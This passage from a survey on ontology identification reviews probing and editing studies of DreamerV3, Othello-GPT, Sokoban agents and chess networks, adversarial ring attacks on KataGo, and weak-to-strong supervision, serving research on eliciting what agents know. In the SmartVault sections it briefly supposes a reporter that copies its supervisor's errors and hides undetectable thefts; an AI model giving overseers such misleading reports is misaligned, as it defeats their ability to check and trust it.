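Few studies have looked for specific concepts inside DreamerV3. *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) looked for a representation of whether the model's own recent predictions had been going wrong. The study used a small, 12-million-parameter version on CartPole, Reacher and Pendulum. It treated a step as surprising if the KL divergence between the predicted and inferred z was above its median.

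A linear probe on h, trained to detect surprising steps, turned out to follow a running count of them:

Cₜ = Σ 0.95ⁱ · 1[step t − i was surprising]

A surprise at the current step adds 1 to the count, and one from 20 steps ago adds 0.36. On CartPole, this count explained 80% of the variation in the probe's output, while the current surprise explained 52%. The fit was similar on Pendulum (86%) but poor on Reacher (26%). Someone questioning a planning agent could use a signal like this to judge when the agent's imagined futures might be unreliable.

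The evidence that DreamerV3 uses the signal is weak. Aadithiyan removed the probe's direction from h and found that the probe's score fell far more than it did for 50 random directions. But removing the direction that a probe uses is bound to change its score. The effect persisted over later steps, which suggests that the network carries the information forward, but the error in the network's next prediction did not clearly change in any of five training runs.

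Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, measured behaviour instead. They report that subnetworks with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters can retain the agent's full performance. Their edits to these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. This is stronger evidence of control than a change in a probe's score, but an edit can work without revealing which human concept, if any, the edited parameters represent.

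Dreamer 4 will need new tools because *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) replaced the RSSM with two transformers. One compresses video frames, and the other predicts the compressed frames from past frames and actions. The task can influence the predictions only through the agent's actions, because the parts of the network that receive the task cannot pass information back to the world model. The world model also stays frozen while the policy learns from imagined rollouts. A probe trained on the world model's predictions should therefore remain valid when the policy changes, at least in situations similar to the probe's training data. A brief search found no probing study of Dreamer 4 and no study that applied sparse autoencoders to DreamerV3, but such studies may exist.

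## Othello and Sokoban networks as checks on what a probe has found

The networks discussed next either predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without being trained to win, or solve box-pushing puzzles in Sokoban. None is a version of AlphaZero, MuZero or Dreamer, but they matter for ontology identification because researchers have used them for stricter tests of whether a probe has found the right concept and whether the network uses it.

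### A board that the network never sees

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, one playing black and the other white. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on move lists from 20 million games of random legal play. Each move is one of 60 tokens, such as A4. Nothing in the input shows that there is a board, that A4 is next to B4 or that discs have colours.

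The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained another copy. Its error rate was 0.02%.

AlphaZero and Leela receive the board as input, so a probe may succeed partly by reading what was already there. Othello-GPT receives a list of moves and has to work out from all of them which discs have changed colour. Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% they mislabelled on a network with random weights. Small neural networks used as probes mislabelled as few as 1.7%, but still about 26% on the random network, so they could not simply compute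 the board from any scrambled version of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board, but not linearly.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("theirs"), and linear probes then recovered the board almost perfectly.

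| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Small neural network | Black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always choosing the most common label for a square at that point in the game gave 61.8% accuracy. The researchers also probed a network with random weights and got 34% to 37%. This control is weak because about half of all squares are empty, so a probe that always answered "empty" would have done better.

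The labels matter so much because a linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be 1 if Black is the current player and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m·t = 1 and white when m·t = −1. Suppose a linear probe a·m + b·t + c were positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), would give a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which add up to 2c > 0. The two white cases would likewise give 2c < 0, so no such probe exists. The more powerful probe succeeded with the original labels because it is a neural network and can compute m·t.

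### Changing one disc

To test whether the network uses its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until their neural probe reported a different colour for one disc. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

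Nanda and colleagues achieved the same control by adding a multiple of one linear direction to the activations. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

These tests are much stricter than Zhang's intervention on IRIS, which measured only how much the predictions changed. A random disturbance could change Othello-GPT's predicted moves, but it would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves for a particular altered board. The boards that legal play cannot reach also test whether the predicted moves match the legal ones in situations that training could not have covered.

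This makes Othello-GPT a small, completed case of ontology identification. Researchers can find the network's representation of each square, translate it into black and white by checking whose turn it is, and edit it with predictable results. This was difficult at first because they had described the board in the wrong terms. People name the discs by colour, but the rules are the same for both players, so a network that represents them as "mine" and "theirs" can use the same computation on every turn. Some attention heads in Othello-GPT do attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

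Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, even though the law of gravity uses the squared distance. Some of the low probe scores in AlphaZero may likewise reflect a poor choice of concept.

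The translation does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. Editing the board still works then, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has more than one way to find legal moves. The better labels also came from a researcher's insight rather than a general procedure. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the search for the board to other language models, but a larger world would probably contain many more mismatches than Othello.

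### Learning a new task from the board

A network could represent the board but not use it when learning a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by assigning each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1. They trained a network on 100 labelled move lists and recorded its answers for other lists, then repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. Two lists can contain the same moves in a different order and lead to the same board. A network that generalises from the board should give such lists the same label, while its labels for different boards should often differ.

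The researchers gave each network one score for treating identical boards alike and another for telling different boards apart. Higher is better for both. They compared networks already trained to predict Othello moves with networks that started from random weights. They also trained both kinds on three simpler questions about the board. These are the results for a transformer:

| Test | Starting from random weights | Already trained on Othello moves |
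|---|---|---|
| Treats identical boards alike | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Tells different boards apart | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Does Black or White have more discs? | 75.4% correct | 95.6% correct |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% correct | 96.5% correct |
| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% correct | 99.6% correct |

Vafa and colleagues conclude from the first two scores that the network has little tendency to generalise from the board. They suggest that it groups boards by their legal moves instead. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.458 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they did not. When they trained networks to output the full board, the outputs often had some wrong squares but still gave the right set of legal moves. This resembles value equivalence in MuZero, since training on legal moves does not directly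 require a network to distinguish boards that allow the same ones.

However, the last three rows show that the earlier training helped the transformer learn facts about the board, as one would expect if the transformer had a usable representation of the board. The random-label test may also be too strict, because it would penalize a network that reads the board but tends to give similar answers for similar boards, and the boards in this test all came from short openings. The results are therefore better evidence that the network weights board features unequally than that it has no model of the board.

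The same researchers found a clearer failure in a transformer trained on orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict gravitational force, which in Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. When they searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The search found the correct law every time for a simple model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

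A planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network could not have learned the mass from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two known forces from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out, but the formulas were still wrong. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses and again did not recover Newton's law. The network could evidently predict where a planet goes next without representing force in a form it could easily use.

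### A plan drawn on the Sokoban grid

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so a single bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent called DRC on 8×8 grids with four boxes. DRC is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate world model or search procedure. Its network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 activations per square, and runs through all three layers three times before each action.

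Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts at each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". A program assigns the labels from the whole episode, so they describe the agent's future behaviour rather than the current board.

For the agent's own movements, a linear probe on one square's activations in the second layer had an average F1 score of about 0.86, while the same kind of probe on the raw input scored 0.23. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and averaging it over the five labels keeps the very common "never" from dominating. When the probes used a 3×3 patch instead, the scores were about 0.89 and 0.46 respectively. The neighbouring squares helped the probe on the raw input far more, which suggests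 that the network stores most of each square's part of the plan at that square.

The decoded plan changes while the agent stands still. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the plan became a better prediction of its later actions. In one type of puzzle, a box and a nearby target stand at the entrance to a corridor, and another box waits at the far end. The agent first plans to push the near box onto the target, which would block the corridor. The plan then grows backwards from the far box until it reaches the entrance, and the agent revises the first push. The agent solved at least half the puzzles with two-square corridors without waiting, but needed three waiting steps to do the same with 14-square corridors.

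### Writing a different plan

Bush and colleagues changed this plan to check that the agent follows it. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the direction that would lead the agent or the box along it. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent solved the whole puzzle by the long route.

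| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same edit with random probes | Box takes the long route | Same edit with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers made the 200 puzzles of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The random probes had the same strength as the trained ones, and their success rates varied widely. The first layer's result for boxes is therefore not very convincing, but the third layer's results are strong.

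In a separate experiment, the agent solved none of 200 corridor puzzles without time to wait, but writing part of the correct plan into its activations let it solve many of them immediately. General disruption could more easily explain a switch to a worse route than this improvement. The study of look-ahead in Leela had no such result, because adding a probe's direction did not make the network choose a particular different move.

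### From a probe to the mechanism

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network's plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. It also found that the agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more time to compute.

The follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explains how the network builds the plan. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 that store paths. For example, high activation in a "down" channel at a square means a box on that square will move down. The researchers could therefore read the plan from the channels without a probe.

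Erasing the information the path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percentage points. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 points. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also did this to 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3 points.

They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than using a probe for box movements (82.5%). For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using the probe worked 20.7%. Editing channels that hold only the next action worked more than 98% of the time, but this result is less informative because those channels are close to the output.

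The network extends a path using small grids of weights called kernels, which pass activation between neighbouring squares. Suppose a box has to move down twice and then right twice to reach a target. A forward kernel copies "down" from the box's square to the one below. A backward kernel starts at the target and copies "right" to the squares on its left. Other kernels turn "down" into "right" where the path bends. These have smaller weights, so the network tends to extend paths straight when it can. Walls produce negative activations, which the kernels pass back along a blocked path. This erases the path's last steps, so another route can replace it.

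Taufeeque and colleagues used this explanation to extend what the network could do. They multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which helps long paths stay active, and the agent solved a 40×40 puzzle although it had trained only on 10×10 grids. They found similar channels and kernels in four other training runs. The explanation is partial because they could not interpret 21 of the channels. The network's design also made the mechanism easier to find, since it keeps separate activations for every square, much as Leela's does.

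### Grading concepts found without labels

Few networks have channels that people can interpret by inspection. In Othello-GPT, "my disc is on D3" corresponds to a direction across many activations, and researchers found it only after choosing labels for a probe. Sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, can search for such directions. They turn activations x into a much longer list of features f and then reconstruct x from it:

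f = ReLU(Ex + b)
x̂ = Df + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training learns E, D, b and d by minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ. The second term keeps most features at or near zero, much like the penalty on McGrath and colleagues' sparse probes. Each column of D is the direction for one feature. Ideally, one feature would be active exactly when my disc is on D3.

Nobody has a list of the features that a good autoencoder should find in an ordinary language model. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) addresses this by using networks trained on board games, where a program can compute the correct value of many properties of the board. It bases its autoencoder scores on these properties and also trains linear probes for comparison.

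For example, suppose the property "there is a knight on f3" holds in 100 test positions. If a feature is active in 80 of them and in 20 other positions, the knight is there in 80% of the positions where the feature is active, and the feature is active in 80% of the positions with the knight, so its F1 score is 0.8. The feature with the highest score is the best match for that property, and the best scores across all properties show how much of the board the autoencoder has recovered.

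The same researchers proposed a training method called p-annealing, which changes the penalty from Σfᵢ to Σfᵢᵖ and lowers p below 1 during training. With p = 1, the penalty is 1 for either one feature with a value of 1 or two features with values of 0.5. With p = 0.5, the penalty is still 1 for the single feature but about 1.41 for the pair, so it more strongly favors representing each property with a single feature.

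This is the closest thing to a graded test of finding concepts without labels. The concept vectors that Schut and colleagues took from AlphaZero's search trees had no comparable list of correct answers. But a feature's grade depends on which concepts are on the list. A perfect feature for "my disc is on D3" would seem to fail if the list contained only "a black disc is on D3", because the two mean the same thing only on Black's turns. A feature for an idea that no player had named would get no credit.

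## Where games and simulators stop being good testbeds

Researchers can grade features from a board-game network because a program can compute the right answer for every position, but they will have no such program when they question an AI about the real world. Games and simulators differ from the real-world case in other ways, most of which also make human concepts easier to find. Researchers can remove some of these differences by changing the game, the concept or the source of the labels.

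### Concepts without an agreed definition

McGrath and colleagues could probe for a concept only if somebody had written it as a function of the board. Writing a function for "the diamond is on the pedestal" would be almost as easy, but writing one for "the patient consented" would be much harder. People who know all the facts can still disagree about whether a patient consented, and in those cases there is no correct label for a probe to match.

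Chess players also use vague terms, such as initiative and harmony. A researcher could ask 20 masters which side has the initiative in a set of positions, then check whether a probe is confident where the masters agree and uncertain where they don't. Their judgements would be slower to collect than Stockfish's scores, but the test would resemble the real problem more closely.

It may also be enough for a reporter to recognise clear cases and answer "unclear" in the rest. A planner could then restrict itself to plans with clearly good outcomes. But where the clear cases end depends partly on what people care about. Suppose the SmartVault's owners have labelled the diamond safe in many examples where somebody moves or rotates it. A new plan would irradiate the diamond and turn it green. Moving the diamond and turning it green are both physical changes to the same stone, but the owners would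 probably object only to the second, and their examples don't cover it. Games rarely raise this difficulty because the rules determine which changes matter.

In chess and Go, everyone can also see the complete state. In a simulator, the researcher can easily hide part of the world from both the agent and the human labelers, then use the full state to score the probe.

### Concepts that people developed to win

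Chess players developed concepts like king safety and the bishop pair because they helped them win, and DeepMind trained AlphaZero to win at the same game. Some overlap between their concepts was therefore likely, even if learned ontologies usually differ a lot from human ones. Pálsson and Björnsson's results are consistent with this explanation, since the concepts that mattered more to playing strength tended to be easier to decode. Agents in the real world may have goals that cover only a small part of what people care about, so they may share fewer human concepts.

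Researchers can respond by probing for concepts that people use but that don't affect the reward. Dead cells in Hex are one example, and both the agent and the probes did worse on them.

A stronger test would keep the board and change the goal. In antichess, players must capture whenever they can, and a player wins by losing every piece. The king has no special status. A researcher could train an AlphaZero-style agent on antichess, then probe it for concepts from ordinary chess, such as whether White's king would be in check. The researcher would also need to probe an untrained network and one trained on ordinary chess. If the antichess agent represented check no better than the untrained network did, the match between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones would be due largely to the goal that AlphaZero shares with human players.

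### Rules that never change

The rules of chess stay the same throughout training, so a chess program never has to revise its ontology as the diamond maximiser did when it discovered nuclei. Its representation still changes as it learns. McGrath and colleagues trained a new probe for every checkpoint, which shows when a concept becomes decodable. Freezing a probe from one checkpoint and applying it to later ones would show how long its translation of the program's representation into human concepts stays accurate.

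Chess variants offer a partial remedy. DeepMind has trained AlphaZero on several, including chess without castling, but it trained a separate network for each. A closer test would change the rules and continue training the same network. If the researcher banned castling, the definition of the bishop pair would stay the same, so a failure of the old probe would mean that the network had changed how it represents the concept. King safety would be harder to judge. A king in the centre could no longer castle to safety, and the researcher would have to decide whether the old concept should take this into account. The diamond maximiser's programmers similarly have to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond.

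Even so, changing the rules of a game keeps the same pieces and squares, whereas the discovery of nuclei changed our account of what matter is made of. A simulator could imitate that kind of discovery more closely. An agent could first learn to predict bouncing balls from blurry images, then receive sharper images in which each ball is visibly a cluster of particles. The researcher could check whether a probe for a ball's position still works once the agent has learned to predict the particles.

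### A ring of stones in Go

Attacks on Go programs show that a strong agent doesn't always apply a basic concept correctly, even in a world as small as a board game. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Beginners learn early that a group is alive if the opponent can't capture it.

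In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. During tree search, the attacker used its own network to choose moves and KataGo's to predict the replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

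The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

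The researchers estimate that KataGo at 4,096 steps is already much stronger than the best human players. The attacker isn't a strong player in general, since it loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. Each time, they trained new attackers against the defended program:

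| Defence | Search steps per move | New ring attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The program that went through nine rounds of training usually beat all the earlier attackers. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of that program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 steps but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The December 2023 version also had a weakness that didn't involve a ring, and a different attacker exploited it in 91% of games at 512 steps.

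A search found no defence published in 2025 or 2026 that withstands newly trained attackers. Current versions of KataGo may be harder to beat than the ones Tseng and colleagues tested.

Tseng and colleagues conclude from play that the best Go programs "fail to represent" ring shapes, but KataGo's activations suggest that it may detect the ring and misjudge whether the group is alive. Wang and colleagues compared the activations in two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. The extra training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. Separate probes for "this group forms a ring" and "this group is alive" would help settle whether KataGo detects the ring.

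Either way, a probe for living groups could score almost perfectly on ordinary games without revealing the problem. If KataGo represents the doomed ring as alive, a direct translator would translate that representation correctly and so falsely report that the ring is alive. KataGo's training included an extra output that predicts which player will own each point on the board, but correct labels for this closely related concept did not remove the weakness.

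Researchers could look for such failures in probes as well. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an attacker that chooses the legal move that maximises the error of a board-state probe at each turn. A second attacker chooses the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Running both would help to show whether the fault is in the probe or the model. If the probe gets the board wrong but the model still predicts only legal moves, the probe has probably failed to read what the model represents.

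### Correct labels and no observer

A chess position contains no human observer for a plan to deceive, and the program that labels it has access to the full position. A human simulator would have no human errors to reproduce, so it would rarely differ from a direct translator. The best remedy is to use a labeller that makes mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI by training strong language models on the answers of weaker ones. One of their tasks was to find the first move of a Lichess puzzle from a list of the moves played so far. They trained a small model on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers and had it answer another 50,000. They then trained a larger model on those answers, mistakes included, and tested it on 5,000 new puzzles. To score the larger model, the student, they calculated the share of the performance gap it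 recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the student 32% and the ceiling model 50%, the student has recovered 12 points of the 30-point gap, a PGR of 40%.

On chess, PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. With the same supervisor, larger students had lower PGR, the opposite of the trend on language tasks. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without puzzle training. Results improved when the researchers worked up through two intermediate models, each trained on the answers of the one before. This suggests that small steps between supervisor and student are safer, although using intermediate models helped little or not at all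 on the other tasks.

Another of their experiments used correct labels, but only for easy cases. This is closer to how the SmartVault's owners train a reporter, which they need for the hard cases. The researchers trained models on puzzles that people find easy, with cut-offs from 800 to 1,300 on Lichess's difficulty scale. The models improved on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than any they had trained on. But on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher, the training didn't help, and sometimes made them slightly worse.

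Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tried to discard the supervisor's mistakes before training. They trained a small neural network to predict, from the supervisor's last-layer activations, whether its answer to a puzzle was correct. The students then learned only from the answers that this filter trusted most. These are some of the results on new puzzles:

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student trained on unfiltered answers | On filtered answers | On correct answers |
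|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Training with the filter matched or beat training on correct answers for most of the Qwen3 students, but fell well short of it for the two bigger OLMo2 models. The researchers report that OLMo2-13B recovered 76% of the possible improvement, but they measured this from the untrained student's score of 0%. It recovered 50% by Burns's formula, which starts from the supervisor's score of 28.5%.

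Filtered answers can beat correct ones partly because the filter selects different puzzles. When the researchers kept the filter's puzzles for Qwen3-14B but replaced the supervisor's answers with the official solutions, accuracy fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%. The official solutions are also imperfect labels, since about 5% of the filtered answers differed from them and Stockfish often rated the supervisor's move higher.

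The filter is in effect a probe for "my answer is correct", and Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed correctly labelled puzzles from the same source to train it. The SmartVault's owners could train such a filter on thefts they understand, but not on thefts they can't detect. The researchers' filter also became less reliable when they applied it to a different type of task, for example when they went from multiple-choice questions to chess.

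### A checker that sees one move ahead

A chess test could imitate the SmartVault more closely by making the labeller's mistakes systematic. In a hypothetical test, the concept could be "White can win the black queen", meaning that White can force its capture for less than a queen in return. A strong engine supplies the true answers by searching many moves ahead. The training labels come from a checker that looks only one move ahead and answers "yes" whenever White can capture the queen immediately.

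The checker makes two kinds of mistake. It returns "no" when a white knight can move to a square where it attacks both the king and the queen, even though White will win the queen a move later. If White's queen can take Black's and Black can recapture, the checker returns "yes", although White can only trade queens.

The researcher trains a linear probe on Leela's activations and scores it only in positions where the checker is wrong. Suppose this happens in 5,000 out of 100,000 test positions:

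| What the probe does | Accuracy on all positions | Accuracy where the checker is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the checker | 95% | 0% |
| Follows the truth in 60% of the disagreements and is right elsewhere | 98% | 60% |
| Always follows the truth | 100% | 100% |

All three would score well on the usual measure. The test also needs equal numbers of the two kinds of mistake, because if every disagreement were a missed knight move, a probe that always answered "yes" would score 100%.

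The researcher could reasonably train the probe only on positions where the checker is right, so that the checker's rule and the truth fit the labels equally well, as in the simple cases in the SmartVault. Or the researcher could include the checker's mistakes, which favours a probe that copies them. An experiment with linear probes by Burns and colleagues suggests that the second version would be hard. The student barely improved on its supervisor when the supervisor's errors followed from features also available to the student, but did much better when the same number of errors were random. The checker's mistakes follow a simple rule, so a probe could easily learn them.

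A low score could have several causes, so the researcher should also train the same kind of probe on the engine's labels and test it on the same disagreements. If this probe also fails, the faulty labels aren't the main problem, and Leela may not represent the concept in a form a linear probe can read. The researcher could also leave one type of tactic out of the training positions to check whether the match extends to unfamiliar cases.

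This design still lacks an observer inside the agent's world. Leela does not need to represent the checker's opinion, while an AI trained on human writing will probably represent what people believe. A researcher could add an observer by training Leela to predict the checker's answer as an extra output, so that its activations contain both the true answer and the checker's. Burns and colleagues tried an extreme version on language tasks by writing the weak model's answer into the prompt. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers had raised PGR to about 80% on the original tasks, but with the weak answer in the prompt, PGR reached only about 5%. A probe that still followed the truth when the checker's answer was equally easy to read would be much better evidence than any current chess result.

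### Do learners converge on natural concepts?

How much such a success would prove depends partly on whether different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth proposed in 2020 that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", which would be easier for people to elicit. On this view, game results such as AlphaZero's nearly standard piece values and Othello-GPT's representation of the board are early examples of a general pattern. Burns and colleagues also found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, as one might expect if the correct concept were more natural to them than the supervisor's version.

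Christiano and colleagues at ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case. Many successes in board games would still be weak evidence that a method meets that standard, because each of these agents could predict its observations without any concept that people lack. Others accept that ordinary training might produce the right translation by default but think relying on this without a better argument would be reckless.

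Burns and colleagues also caution that their models had read human chess games, which may have made good moves artificially easy to elicit. They add that future models may be much better at imitating human errors than today's strong models are at imitating weak models.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives the optimistic side only limited support, because it assumes that two agents make the same predictions. People worry about ontology identification mainly for agents that predict much better than humans do. The theorem allows small differences, but an agent that can foresee an undetectable theft differs from its owners about whether the theft will happen, which is what they need to ask it.

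The Go attacks also complicate the case for convergence. The ring attack works on at least six programs, including KataGo, Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt, and on the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained. These programs seem to have converged on a way of judging groups that differs from the human one in the same unusual positions. An optimist could reply that they all learned mainly from self-play, which seldom produces such rings, and that more varied games would correct the error. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might correct it, but the nine rounds they tried did not. A good test of the optimistic view would use agents with different goals and training data, and concepts that don't affect their rewards. Current studies contain few such concepts.

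### How much a failure proves

People sometimes defend work on games by arguing that failure in an easy setting is more informative than success. A method that can't find a known concept in a chess network is unlikely to find an unfamiliar one in a far more complex agent, but one that succeeds may have done so because chess is easy.

An example with invented numbers shows when the argument holds. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 proposed methods would work on the real problem. Of those 100, 95 pass a chess test, as do 540 (60%) of the other 900. A method's chance of working on the real problem is then 15% (95 out of 635) if it passes, up from 10% before the test, and 1.4% (5 out of 365) if it fails.

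However, this assumes that almost every method that works on the real problem also works in chess. Games are harder in at least one respect, because AlphaZero never saw anything that people wrote or played. An agent built on a language model has learned from human text, so a method that relies on this could fail on AlphaZero and still work on the language-model agent.

Researchers can also easily blame the wrong thing for a failure. Linear probes seemed to fail on Othello-GPT until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs, so anyone who had dismissed linear probes in general would have been proved wrong within a year. A failure is therefore good evidence against a specific method tested with good controls, but weaker evidence against a whole approach.

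A success would be stronger evidence if the test were harder for bad methods to pass. In the example, 60% of them pass. If only 10% did, 90 bad methods would pass alongside the 95 good ones, and a method that passed would have a 51% chance of working on the real problem. Scoring probes only where the checker is wrong should lower the pass rate of bad methods, because a probe that copies its labeller would no longer pass.
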